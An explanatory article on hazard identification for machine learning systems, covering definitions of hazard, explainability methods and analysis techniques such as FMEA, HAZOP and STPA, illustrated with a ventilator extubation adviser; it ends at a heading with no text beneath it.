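# Hazard identification for machine learning systems and the explanations needed to control each hazard

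## What counts as a hazard and what counts as an explanation

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering in which the people who build a system list the ways it could contribute to harm, ideally before they build it. The practice is long established in aviation and nuclear power, but it is harder to apply to machine learning. A training procedure derives the rule that turns inputs into outputs from many examples, and no programmer writes that rule down. The resulting model is often opaque, meaning that people can read every number inside it and still cannot follow how it turns an input into an output.

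Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to give people an account of what machine learning models do. It matters for hazard identification because preventing a harm generally requires someone to understand a particular fact. For example, a developer may need to find out that the training data left out a group of patients, or a doctor may need to know which reading set off an alarm. Working out who must understand what depends on how we define "hazard" and "explanation", and engineers, standards bodies and computer scientists use both words in conflicting ways.

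### A model that advises on ventilators

Intensive-care patients who cannot breathe unaided may have a tube in the windpipe, connected to a mechanical ventilator. Extubation is the removal of this tube. If doctors remove it too early, the patient may need it back, sometimes urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trained a neural network to help decide when to extubate patients on ventilators. The network uses 25 facts about a patient, including heart rate, level of sedation, ventilator settings and age, to predict whether the patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The training data came from MIMIC-III, a research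 database of intensive-care records. At the time of the paper, no hospital had used the model, and Jia and colleagues caution that their evidence would not be enough to justify using it.

### Harm, risk and the several meanings of "hazard"

The most general definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which is written for committees that draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Removing a patient's breathing tube too early therefore carries less risk when someone who can replace the tube is nearby.

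The British product safety office, OPSS, notes in its lexicon of risk terms that "potential source of harm" is a wide definition, which includes products, substances, processes and premises. In the vocabulary of the IEC, one of the two bodies behind Guide 51, a hazard can be named after its origin or the harm it could cause, so "toxic hazard" (origin) and "drowning hazard" (harm) are both correct.

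The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which teaches a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a hazard much more strictly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power station kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the closest city is. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be something the designers never want, which rules out "aircraft in flight", since aircraft are meant to fly. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" count as causes of hazards rather than hazards, because each refers to one part of the system. Leveson and Thomas insist on this distinction because analysts who start from particular components tend to overlook less obvious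 ways the system can reach the same dangerous state.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, illustrate the scheme with a company that repairs a roof. The loss is a worker's life, and the hazard is a possible fall from the unprotected edge. The system boundary is the edge of the roof under repair, because the company can put up fences there but not on the neighbour's house. They then applied the method to machine learning systems, including a warning system for sepsis in premature infants and an automatic insulin injector, and found that its main concepts could be used with some adaptation.

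*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) uses "hazard" for almost exactly what Leveson and Thomas exclude. It defines an "AI hazard" as an underlying cause, arising somewhere in the life of an AI system, that stops the system from doing what its makers intended. In the paper's example, a pedestrian detector misses darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned ones. The hazard could be biased training data or the developers' choice of what the training procedure should optimise. The paper's method centres on a list of 24 such causes.

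A hypothetical misdiagnosis shows how much these uses differ. A model that reads chest X-rays in an emergency department was trained almost entirely on images from elderly inpatients. It marks a young woman's X-ray as clear, although she has early pneumonia. A doctor at the end of a long shift accepts the result and sends her home, where she is alone as her condition worsens.

| Whose use of "hazard" | What the word picks out | Who could act on it |
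|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | The wrong "clear" result, or the diagnostic product as a whole | Chiefly the manufacturer |
| Leveson and Thomas | A patient with pneumonia is without treatment | Manufacturer and hospital together |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | Training images with too few young patients | The developers who assemble the data |

The first row lists a word on a screen as a hazard, and the medical device standard ISO 14971 similarly gives incorrect information as an example of one. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide for manufacturers, reports that this example often causes confusion because information does not injure anyone directly. Policy documents use "hazard" in another sense. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which presents definitions for governments to share, defines an "AI hazard" as a potentially harmful event and an "AI incident" as one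 in which the harm happens. By these definitions, the misread X-ray would have been a hazard if a second doctor had caught it, but it became an incident when the woman fell ill.

How a team defines a hazard affects what it does next. Developers who record the unrepresentative images as the hazard can collect better images and close the entry, even though a mislabelled scan or an exhausted doctor could still send an untreated patient home. An entry for the untreated patient stays open until someone has considered those causes too, but it gives a data scientist nothing to work on. Both entries are useful, and the simplest solution is to give them different names.

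A system hazard is a state of the whole system that, in bad surrounding conditions, leads to harm. A hazard cause is a fault, weakness or human action that can cause a system hazard. Under this definition, the AI hazards that Schnitzer and colleagues describe are hazard causes. The ventilator model has two obvious system hazards: a patient who still needs the ventilator is breathing without it, and a patient who could manage without it remains intubated. ("Patient is off the ventilator" would be equivalent to "aircraft in flight".) Possible causes include misleading training records, a faulty sensor, and a clinician who follows the model's advice without looking at the patient.

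A control is any measure that removes a hazard, makes it less likely or limits its harm. ISO/IEC call this a risk reduction measure and rank the options from strongest to weakest: a design that is safe in itself, guards and protective devices, and information for users. The ranking rests on experience, since even good guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. An explanation on a clinician's screen looks most like information for users, the weakest option, while an explanation that prompts a developer to remove bad training data contributes to safe design, the strongest.

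### Why there is no specification to check the model against

Safety engineers conventionally ask whether a system meets its stated requirements (verification) and whether those requirements describe the right system (validation). With hand-written software, they can trace requirements to code and test them fairly directly. For example, if a monitor must sound an alarm within ten seconds when a patient's blood oxygen drops below 90%, a reviewer can find the lines of code that implement this requirement, and a tester can check the timing.

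The safety requirement for the ventilator model is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". No document specifies what heart rate, at what level of sedation and on what ventilator setting, makes a patient ready, and the developers could not easily have written one. Jia and colleagues observe that machine learning is most valuable in complex clinical tasks for which no agreed set of rules exists. If clinicians had been able to state the rule, a programmer could have coded it directly.

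Human performance, which developers often use as the standard to beat, varies between clinicians and over time for the same clinician. The training records are no better as a standard, because they show what staff did, which was sometimes wrong. For example, some patients in the data had to be reintubated within 48 hours. Their extubation may have been premature, and a model trained on their records may learn the mistake.

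Developers still have to write requirements. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) assumes that assurance must begin with some definition of acceptably safe behaviour, set out as technical requirements, and treats it as essential to argue that those requirements have no significant gaps. For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448 proposes numerical acceptance criteria. Such criteria can limit how often a model may be wrong, but they don't define which combination of inputs should lead to which output, as a specification normally would.

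If nobody can write the rule in advance, explanations offer a partial solution by letting experts look at the rule the model has learned and judge whether it relies on sensible factors. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), on the approval of safety-critical systems, says that explanations can give the certifying authority confidence in a design and help the end user operate the system. It also reports that in 2021 there were still no concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation of a model was correct.

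### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough for its intended readers to follow directly. Short decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, are standard examples. Whether a model is interpretable depends on its readers and also on its size, since nobody can follow a decision tree with hundreds of branches.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Jia and colleagues argue that an interpretable model is preferable when it performs about as well as an opaque one, but on their data it did not. They scored each candidate on how well it separated patients who were ready from those who were not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The convolutional network they chose scored 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression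 and 0.808 for a decision tree. Not every opaque model outperformed the interpretable ones, since a random forest, which combines many trees, scored 0.748. Because they chose the network, they had to use post hoc methods to explain it.

Post hoc explanations can lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare explaining a decision to drawing a curve through a single point. Infinitely many curves pass through the point, and infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. An explanation from outside that process may agree with the model on every case anyone has checked and differ on others, and the reader may be unable to tell. Sheh and Monteath also note that a printout of every weight in a neural network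 is trivially faithful but useless to a reader.

A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as advice to keep a patient on a ventilator, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. Clinicians at the bedside mostly need local explanations, and a developer or regulator deciding whether to release the model needs global ones. Averaging local explanations over many patients gives a rough global picture, but the average can hide a subgroup for whom the model behaves quite differently.

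### What the methods output

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the inputs using a game theory technique for sharing winnings among players. For the ventilator model, Jia and colleagues used another method, DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity for a real patient with its activity for a reference patient, here a fictitious one with the lowest recorded value of every input. Averaged over the dataset, the scores ranked sedation level first, followed by the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. For an image model, the same kind of score produces a saliency map, which highlights the influential regions.

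A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the opaque one. LIME fits a surrogate around a single case, Anchors produces local if-then rules, and other techniques imitate the whole model. A rule for the ventilator network might be "If the patient is calm and alert and has passed a breathing trial, the prediction is 'ready'."

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The model gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, which strongly favoured continued ventilation. One counterfactual lowered the score to 0.44 by changing five inputs: a different ventilator mode, a lower pressure setting, a successful breathing trial, a slightly faster breathing rate and slightly less oxygen in the blood. A clinician would be unlikely to aim for the last two. Counterfactuals of this kind describe where the model's threshold lies, but they do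 not show what would make the patient ready to come off the ventilator.

Influential training examples are the past cases that most affected a given prediction. The direct way to find them is to delete each case in turn and retrain the model, which takes far too long on a large dataset, so developers estimate the effect with a formula known as an influence function. Where L is the model's error, z a training case and z′ the case under examination, the effect on the error for z′ of giving z slightly more weight is

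−∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value marks z as harmful. The output is a ranked list of training cases. A version of the ventilator model wrongly classified one patient as ready, and the fifteen most harmful cases on that patient's list included three patients whose extubations had failed.

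Prototypes are typical cases that represent many others. An unusual, mislabelled case can strongly influence a model, but it is a poor prototype because it doesn't resemble other cases. A clinician might see the output "This patient is most like training patient 2,107, who stayed on the ventilator."

Concept-based explanations replace raw inputs with ideas that people already use. In TCAV, a user defines a concept, and the method outputs a number for how much that concept matters to a prediction. This suits images, because a score for a single pixel means little to a radiologist. The output might be "Fluid in the lungs raises the heart-failure score in 80% of these images."

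A causal model consists of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow represents a claim that changing one variable changes another, often with a figure for the size of the effect. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) fitted a causal model to the behaviour of an automated-driving model on 1,996 real driving clips that they had deliberately degraded. The causal model included a directed path from altered image brightness to a deviation in the car's trajectory. SHAP, applied to the same system, returned a ranked list, which contains no arrows however carefully it is computed. Priyadershi and colleagues trace this limit to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions.

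These outputs also differ in depth. Sheh and Monteath distinguish between explanations of which inputs a model used, how it used them, and how training produced the model. The DeepLIFT ranking is the shallowest kind. It shows that sedation matters to the ventilator model, but not what level of sedation changes the decision. A counterfactual gives some information about that level. Only the influential training cases lead back to the data, where a developer would have to repair the fault.

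### Transparency, documentation and uncertainty

People often use "explainability" loosely to mean openness in general. Jia and colleagues follow a US Food and Drug Administration workshop that treated explainability as one component of transparency. Transparency also includes telling clinicians that a model is in use, what it is for and which patients it learned from. Schnitzer and colleagues likewise list inadequate transparency to users and lack of explainability as separate causes of problems. In their case study, a neural network detects dangerous faults in power grids. To make the network more transparent, they proposed a dashboard where an operator who receives a warning can see the voltage and current data behind it. The dashboard would not explain how the network reached its conclusion from that data.

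Documentation records what the developers did and why. For the ventilator model, it would include their decision to leave patients with failed extubations out of the training data. An auditor needs this record, and it may reveal a hazard cause that no analysis of the finished model would reveal, but it doesn't explain the model's computation.

An uncertainty estimate helps the user judge how far to rely on an output. The ventilator model's score of 0.93 should be read as one only if roughly 93 in every 100 patients who score about 0.93 need to stay on the ventilator. Even then, the score does not explain the advice to the clinician.

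## How to list hazards before a system is built

Safety engineers have several methods for listing hazards, which differ mainly in where the analyst begins. An analyst can begin with the parts of the design, what the system is supposed to do, the harms that nobody wants, or problems from earlier projects. The starting point affects which hazards are easy to find. None of these methods requires a finished model, so a team that had only decided to build the ventilator adviser could already use all of them.

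### FMEA: how each part can fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component could fail and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Rismani and colleagues trace the method to military engineering in the 1940s and the Apollo programme. It suits equipment whose parts fail in ways engineers already understand, such as pumps and sensors.

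Many teams then rate every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how likely it is to escape notice, with 10 the worst). They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, then work down the list from the highest number. Suppose a patient's blood oxygen sensor can stick at a normal reading, and the team rates this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. Its risk priority number is 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. A screen that sometimes refreshes too slowly gets 4 on every scale, for a risk priority number of 64, so the team would deal with it first.

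The usual objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as twice as bad as a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is. Squaring every severity rating would leave the levels in the same order, so the squares are equally valid on an ordinal scale. But squaring reverses the priorities, because the stuck sensor then scores 81 × 2 × 3 = 486 and the slow screen scores 16 × 4 × 4 = 256. A team can keep the ratings and avoid this problem by reviewing the most severe failures first, whatever their product.

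Hazards are hard to list for a neural network because its weights do not wear out or break, and it computes exactly what training made it compute. The obvious entry in a hazard list is "model gives wrong output", which gives developers little to work on.

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) identifies another gap, which is that a component can contribute to a hazard without failing. The paper judges accuracy by how close an output is to the correct or optimal value, and safety by a threshold on the state of the whole system, so an accurate output can still push the system past that threshold. In the paper's example, a lane-keeping network correctly detects painted lines and accurately measures the distance to them, but the lines are old and no longer mark the lane. The car may then drift into the neighbouring lane, and checking the measurements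 would reveal no error.

Smith and colleagues sort hazardous outputs into four "hazard contribution modes", based on whether the output is accurate and whether it resembles what developers saw during validation. An output can be both accurate and unexpected. They imagine an unmanned aircraft that has learned by trial and reward to avoid collisions, often by banking left. If another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to bank right, and a left turn could be catastrophic. They think developers can largely prevent the expected modes during development, but the unexpected ones need detection and recovery while the system is running. They propose using the modes alongside failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

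The same thing could happen with the ventilator adviser. A model that perfectly reproduced the decisions in its training records would count as accurate even where staff had removed a breathing tube too early.

### HAZOP: how behaviour can depart from what was intended

The chemical industry has used hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) since the 1970s. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and lists the attributes of each node, such as flow or temperature. The team then combines each attribute with a fixed set of guidewords, including "no", "more", "less", "part of", "other than" and "early". For example, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what could result and what would reduce the danger. Working through every combination is tedious, but it makes people consider deviations that nobody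 would have raised in an open discussion.

In a HAZOP, a team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. The ventilator model has no specification, so the team has no intended rule to compare it with. The team can still apply HAZOP to the development process, because developers intend to label records correctly and to collect enough of them.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that applies guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the machine learning life cycle, and the inside of the model. The paper applies it to an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and park in it. A camera sends images to YOLO, a widely used object detector, and the vehicle plans its path from YOLO's output.

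At the system level, HILLS is close to ordinary HAZOP. One deviation is "no action" for the data sent from the camera to the detector. The vehicle then does not correct its course, so the current pushes it into an erratic trajectory. One cause is a temporary loss of sensor data. Qi and colleagues suggest adding an acoustic guidance system or making the vehicle keep a safe distance whenever it is uncertain.

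At the life-cycle level, the nodes are stages of development such as data collection, labelling and the choice of training settings. Some guidewords need new meanings at this level. For example, "less" could mean too little water in a chemical plant, but here it means too little data. Qi and colleagues also add words, including "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which describes data that an attacker has altered. For "wrong label", the consequence is low prediction accuracy, the cause is human error, and the suggested control is to check the labels.

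Qi and colleagues call the problems they find at the two lower levels "latent hazards", because no hardware acts on them directly and they cannot cause an accident by themselves. They are hazard causes under the definitions given earlier. A mislabelled image, for example, harms nobody until a model is trained on it and a vehicle relies on that model.

Inside the model, the analyst assigns one node to each layer of a small network (up to five layers) and groups the layers of a larger network into functional blocks. For a block that extracts the wrong features from an image, Qi and colleagues recommend explanation methods that help locate the layer responsible. They assume problems are easier to deal with at the higher levels, so a team that has already found and controlled every hazard can stop before this stage.

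The links between levels are the weakest part of HILLS. Qi and colleagues link levels by matching guidewords, so "no localisation" during development becomes a candidate cause of "no action" in the water. This works only if the experts choose the same guideword for related problems, and Qi and colleagues concede that the choice is quite subjective. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects by probabilities, but its probabilities are illustrative.

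Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and communicate than STPA, the method that Leveson and Thomas teach. However, a HAZOP team works through one node at a time, so it can miss a hazard that arises when every node does what its designers intended but the combination is unsafe.

### STPA: how control can be inadequate

Leveson developed the theory behind System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s, when software was making it harder to explain accidents as the result of broken parts. In this theory, safety depends on people, organisations and machines keeping adequate control over a process. STPA has four steps.

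1. The analyst lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid, draws the boundary of the system, and derives the system hazards that could lead to those losses.
2. The analyst draws the control structure. It shows each controller, the process that it controls, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program, and the diagram also records its process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.
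3. For each control action, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. An action may be missing when someone needs it, or present when it is dangerous. It may come too early, too late or out of order, or it may last for the wrong length of time. Each entry names the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard.
4. The analyst constructs loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely. Common reasons include missing feedback and a mistaken process model. The scenarios lead to safety requirements.

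Rismani and colleagues adapted these steps to machine learning in a guideline called PHASE, which defines loss more broadly. For the sepsis warning system, they listed the infant's injury or death as losses, along with wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation and a breach of the patient's privacy. They drew boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

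They also found that a machine learning component's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis system normally advises a physician, who decides what to do. If the hospital requires physicians to follow the system's alerts, the software in effect controls the physician, even though its code is the same. An analyst who drew the diagram from the software's technical description would miss this.

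The scenarios that Rismani and colleagues describe as specific to AI involve change over time. For example, developers retrain a model or a hospital starts using it more widely, but the safeguards still fit the earlier model or use. Other scenarios are familiar from older technology. For example, model builders often inherit a dataset from another group and have no way to ask how that group collected it.

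STPA is most useful when nothing is obviously broken. In one example from Rismani and colleagues, a clinician trusts a sepsis alert too much, or misreads it, and misdiagnoses an infant. They point out that an audit of the alert model alone could find its performance acceptable, because the danger comes from the combination of an imperfect model and a clinician who misunderstands it.

STPA fits some relationships badly. Rismani and colleagues note that it reduces all interaction to control and feedback, which leaves little room for coworkers who influence one another or decide together. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team needs another way to decide which scenarios deserve most attention. The trained network usually appears in the diagram as a single box. STPA can lead the analyst to ask what happens if the network is wrong, but finding out how it became wrong requires examining the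 data and the training more closely, and guidewords are useful for that.

### Checklists: problems that others have already met

A checklist saves a team from rediscovering known problems. The AI Hazard Management framework of Schnitzer and colleagues classifies each of its 24 hazard causes by life-cycle stage, mode and level. The stage shows when to address the cause, from project scoping to monitoring after release. The mode determines how to address it. Developers can measure a technical cause, while a socio-technical cause also requires judgement about social values. A procedural cause arises from what people do during development and usually calls for a written justification that somebody else reviews. The level shows whether the software's developers should act or a wider group that includes experts in its use.

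| Entry | Life-cycle stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate description of the conditions of use | All except modelling | Procedural | Application |
| Discriminative data bias | Data collection and preparation | Socio-technical | System |
| Incorrect data labels | Data collection and preparation | Technical | System |
| Test data used during development | Data collection and preparation | Procedural | System |
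| Lack of explainability | Modelling | Socio-technical | System |
| Data drift: inputs gradually come to differ from the training data | Monitoring and maintenance | Technical | System |

"System" has a narrow meaning in this table. It covers only the AI software, and "application" adds the hardware and the surroundings.

At each stage of development, the team selects the hazards on its list that could arise then. It discards any that don't apply to its project and writes down why. For each remaining hazard, it sets a test and a tolerable limit. If a problem exceeds the limit, the team tries to reduce it and tests again.

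Schnitzer and colleagues tried the process on the neural network that detects faults in power grids. These faults can start wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to identify. The trial was a simulation based on an interview with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. The interview took four hours over three sessions and covered four entries.

They dismissed discriminative bias because the model's only inputs are voltage and current. Under "lack of robustness", they judged a deliberate attack extremely unlikely but took noisy measurements seriously. They proposed simulating disturbed data, setting a maximum acceptable drop in performance, and retraining the network if the drop exceeded that limit. They treated data drift as relevant because climate varies between grids, and proposed retraining for new locations and regularly comparing incoming data with the training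 data. The remaining entry, on transparency to users, led to the operators' dashboard described earlier.

The case shows that a developer can follow the process and reach sensible decisions. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude from it that the framework is effective, but they describe what the team would do if a test failed, and they don't compare the result with what the same developers would have done without the list.

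A checklist's contents also reflect its compilers' concerns. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes an older classification of 64 software risks in which only two, safety and human factors, concern the users. Almost all the others are threats to the project's success, so a manager could have worked through the list conscientiously and hardly thought about the people the software might hurt. Schnitzer and colleagues say that their list mainly covers problems of deep neural networks because they compiled it with the power-grid project in mind.

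Tan and colleagues divide their list into first-order risks, which arise from choices about design and use, and second-order risks, which follow when the system interacts with the world. They include the intended use itself as a source of risk. A program that scores essays slightly inaccurately does little damage if it gives feedback on ungraded homework, but it could change a student's future if it marks a national examination. They also warn that if a framework leaves "risk" abstract, each assessor has to define it, and their assessments may be incomplete and inconsistent.

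### An illustration: the ventilator adviser

The following illustrative analysis uses the model that Jia and colleagues built. They did not do the analysis, and the details about hospitals and staff are invented.

The main losses are a patient's death and lasting damage to a patient's health. The two system hazards already identified can lead to these losses. They arise when staff remove the tube too early (A) or too late (B).

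The control structure has the patient and the ventilator at the bottom. The clinician controls both and receives feedback from the monitors, examinations of the patient and the adviser's score. The adviser receives the patient's data and gives advice. The development team controls the adviser by choosing its training data and later updating it, and needs feedback from the hospital about how well it works. Hospital managers decide whether clinicians may ignore the advice.

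Several unsafe control actions are possible. The clinician could remove the tube while the patient still needs support, or leave it in when the patient is ready to have it removed. The adviser could report "ready" for a patient who is not. The development team could leave the model unchanged after an incident that should have led to a correction.

The analyst then asks why a clinician would remove the tube on bad advice. In one loss scenario, the adviser has been right for weeks, the unit is short of staff, and the clinician has stopped examining patients before acting on the score. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The analyst records the hazard as item E, a clinician follows wrong advice unchecked.

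To find out why the advice might be wrong, the analyst applies guidewords to the stages of development. Applying "other than" to what the model learns raises the possibility that it has learned something other than the patient's condition. Suppose that staff at the hospital that supplied the records switch the ventilator to a particular mode once they have decided to extubate. The mode then predicts extubation very well in the training data, because it reflects a decision already made. The prediction fails at a hospital where staff use the mode differently. A shortcut is a pattern like this one, which predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that fails in use. Item C is that the model uses a shortcut specific to one hospital. Ventilator mode ranked third among the real network's inputs, which is a reason to check for this shortcut but does not show that the network uses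 it.

Applying "less" to patient records suggests that the data may contain too few patients of some kind, such as those with a rare muscle disease. Item D is that the model performs worse for a rare patient group. Overall accuracy would barely reveal this, because if one patient in a hundred has the disease, the model could be wrong about all of them and lose at most one percentage point.

Applying "No" to the feedback between the hospital and the development team leads to item F. A patient needs urgent reintubation, and the hospital wants to know why the adviser gave a "ready" result. The hospital's computers stored the score but not the 25 inputs or the model version, so nobody can reconstruct the output.

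| Item | What it is | How the analysis reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Staff remove the tube too early | System hazard | From the losses |
| B. Staff remove the tube too late | System hazard | From the losses |
| C. The model uses a shortcut peculiar to one hospital | Hazard cause | "Other than", applied to what the model learns |
| D. The model is worse for a rare patient group | Hazard cause | "Less", applied to patient records |
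| E. A clinician follows wrong advice unchecked | Hazard cause | Loss scenario for the clinician's action |
| F. Nobody can reconstruct a past output | Failure to learn from incidents | "No", applied to feedback from the hospital |

C and D can each produce wrong advice in either direction, and E lets that advice reach the patient, so any of the three can contribute to A or B. F leaves the hospital unable to tell whether C, D or something else caused the harm, so the same cause can harm another patient. The missing record does not itself make anyone remove a tube. The people who deal with these items also need different explanations, because a clinician at the bedside cannot repair a dataset and a developer does not see the patient.

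Schnitzer and colleagues' checklist would have helped with some of these items. Its entry on insufficient data representation corresponds closely to D. It has no entry for shortcuts, so a team would have to reach C through a more general entry, such as "lack of data understanding". The entries nearest to E concern the degree of automation and transparency to users, but neither describes a clinician who has stopped checking. The entry on documentation covers decisions made during development, not the stored inputs missing in F. The checklist also includes data drift, deliberate poisoning of the training data and inadequate hardware, none of which appear in the analysis above.

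### From the list to requirements for the model

Once a team has identified the system's hazards, it has to decide how much the model must do to prevent them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process for this. The process helps developers build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

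In the first stage, called scoping, the team starts with safety requirements for the whole system and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the machine learning component. It uses these to assign some of the requirements to the component, in terms that do not depend on any machine learning technique. In one example, a car's object detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. In the next stage, the team turns this into a requirement that a developer can test on a model. Each box the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

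For the ventilator adviser, hazard A leads to the system requirement that staff do not extubate a patient who still needs support. The adviser could meet part of that requirement, and a bedside breathing trial could meet the rest. Hawkins and colleagues allow a team to demand less of the machine learning component when other components provide a backup. They also tell the team to consider what people contribute, including their tendency towards automation bias. Item E therefore affects how well the model must perform. If clinicians skip the breathing trial whenever the score looks favourable, the trial provides little backup, and a requirement that relies on it is too lenient.

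Hawkins and colleagues limit their process to the machine learning component. The component's safety argument explicitly assumes that the requirements allocated to it are correct, and the justification for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. This division of labour is reasonable, but if the earlier analysis missed a hazard, no requirement will address it. Developers could then satisfy every requirement without controlling that hazard.

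### Cost, completeness and agreement between analysts

Researchers have published many demonstrations of these methods on machine learning systems, but much less on how well the methods work. They mostly mention the effort involved only in passing. For the insulin injector, a member of Rismani's team met two researchers every month for eight months. For their third case, an image generator, the team held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The power-grid interview took about an hour per entry, so all 24 entries would take about 24 hours, not including any testing.

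*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method begin with a pilot, in which one or two people analyse a single threat. It estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA well enough in a few weeks. Later analyses should take less effort because they can reuse parts of the first.

Most machine learning developers do not work in system safety. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which practitioners found hazard analysis methods slow, heavy on paperwork and hard to fit into rapid development. Many also lacked the expertise to use them, which can make an analysis less thorough. In interviews, practitioners said that they would need incentives, resources and support from managers to adopt these methods.

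The completeness of a hazard list is difficult to measure because nobody has a full list of a new system's hazards to compare it with. Rismani and colleagues checked their results against published research and expert opinion, and they say their loss scenarios are not exhaustive. Such checks can reveal missing hazards that other people already know about, but they are less useful for the unfamiliar hazards that STPA is supposed to find.

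Agreement between analysts should be easier to study. Researchers could have several analysts examine the same system separately, then count how many hazards their lists share. The PHASE case studies can't be used to measure this because one author carried out all three analyses and the co-authors reviewed them. Rismani and colleagues accept that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and they recommend that a diverse group of analysts compare their lists. This is sensible advice, but until agreement is measured, a team cannot know how many analysts would be enough.

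Language models could reduce the cost. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help with an STPA of an application that recommends hiking trails, and identified 20 stakeholders and 145 losses. Analysing all the losses then took a few minutes and less than $2, and produced 1,159 hazards. Under human supervision, the model helped merge similar hazards into a list of 50. One was that the application might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated some of the hazards without the systematic analysis.

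Their paper argues a position and illustrates it with one example, so it does not test whether the list is good. The list's length is weak evidence of its quality, because a model can always generate more entries. Some of the 50 entries are not hazards in Leveson and Thomas's sense. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a control that someone might add, and the analyst still has to work out what harm it would prevent. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. They explored controls for only three of the 50 hazards, and the model helped them find 10 to 15 options for each. They also warn that developers without safety training may rely too much on the model and produce a superficial analysis.

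*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of language models that draft safety analyses. These models can cite standards that do not exist, or write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool that checks for these faults and withholds the shareable version of a report until an engineer has fixed them or written a reason for an exception. They also gave the model 21 written principles for safety analysis. On 20 test cases designed to provoke mistakes, the principles raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not. This is good evidence that specific instructions improve what the model writes, but it does not show that the model finds more of the real hazards.

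Tetteh and colleagues also ran the tool with models from five companies, which listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version of the tool compared these lists by matching the entries' identifiers, and it reported total disagreement when two models had merely used different names for the same controller. They then compared the words in each entry. Comparing meanings instead raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. They regard that figure as an upper limit, but the gap is large enough to matter for studies of human analysts, who also describe the same hazard in different words. Researchers would have to decide what counts as the same hazard before they could report how often two people agree.

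For every control action in the diagram, Tetteh and colleagues' tool requires the model to address all four types of unsafe control action, either by filling in an entry or by explaining why the type does not apply. But the model writes the control structure itself without a template, so it could leave out something important. If it left the hospital managers out of the ventilator adviser's diagram, the tool would never prompt anyone to consider a rule that obliges clinicians to follow the advice.

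## Whether opacity is itself a hazard

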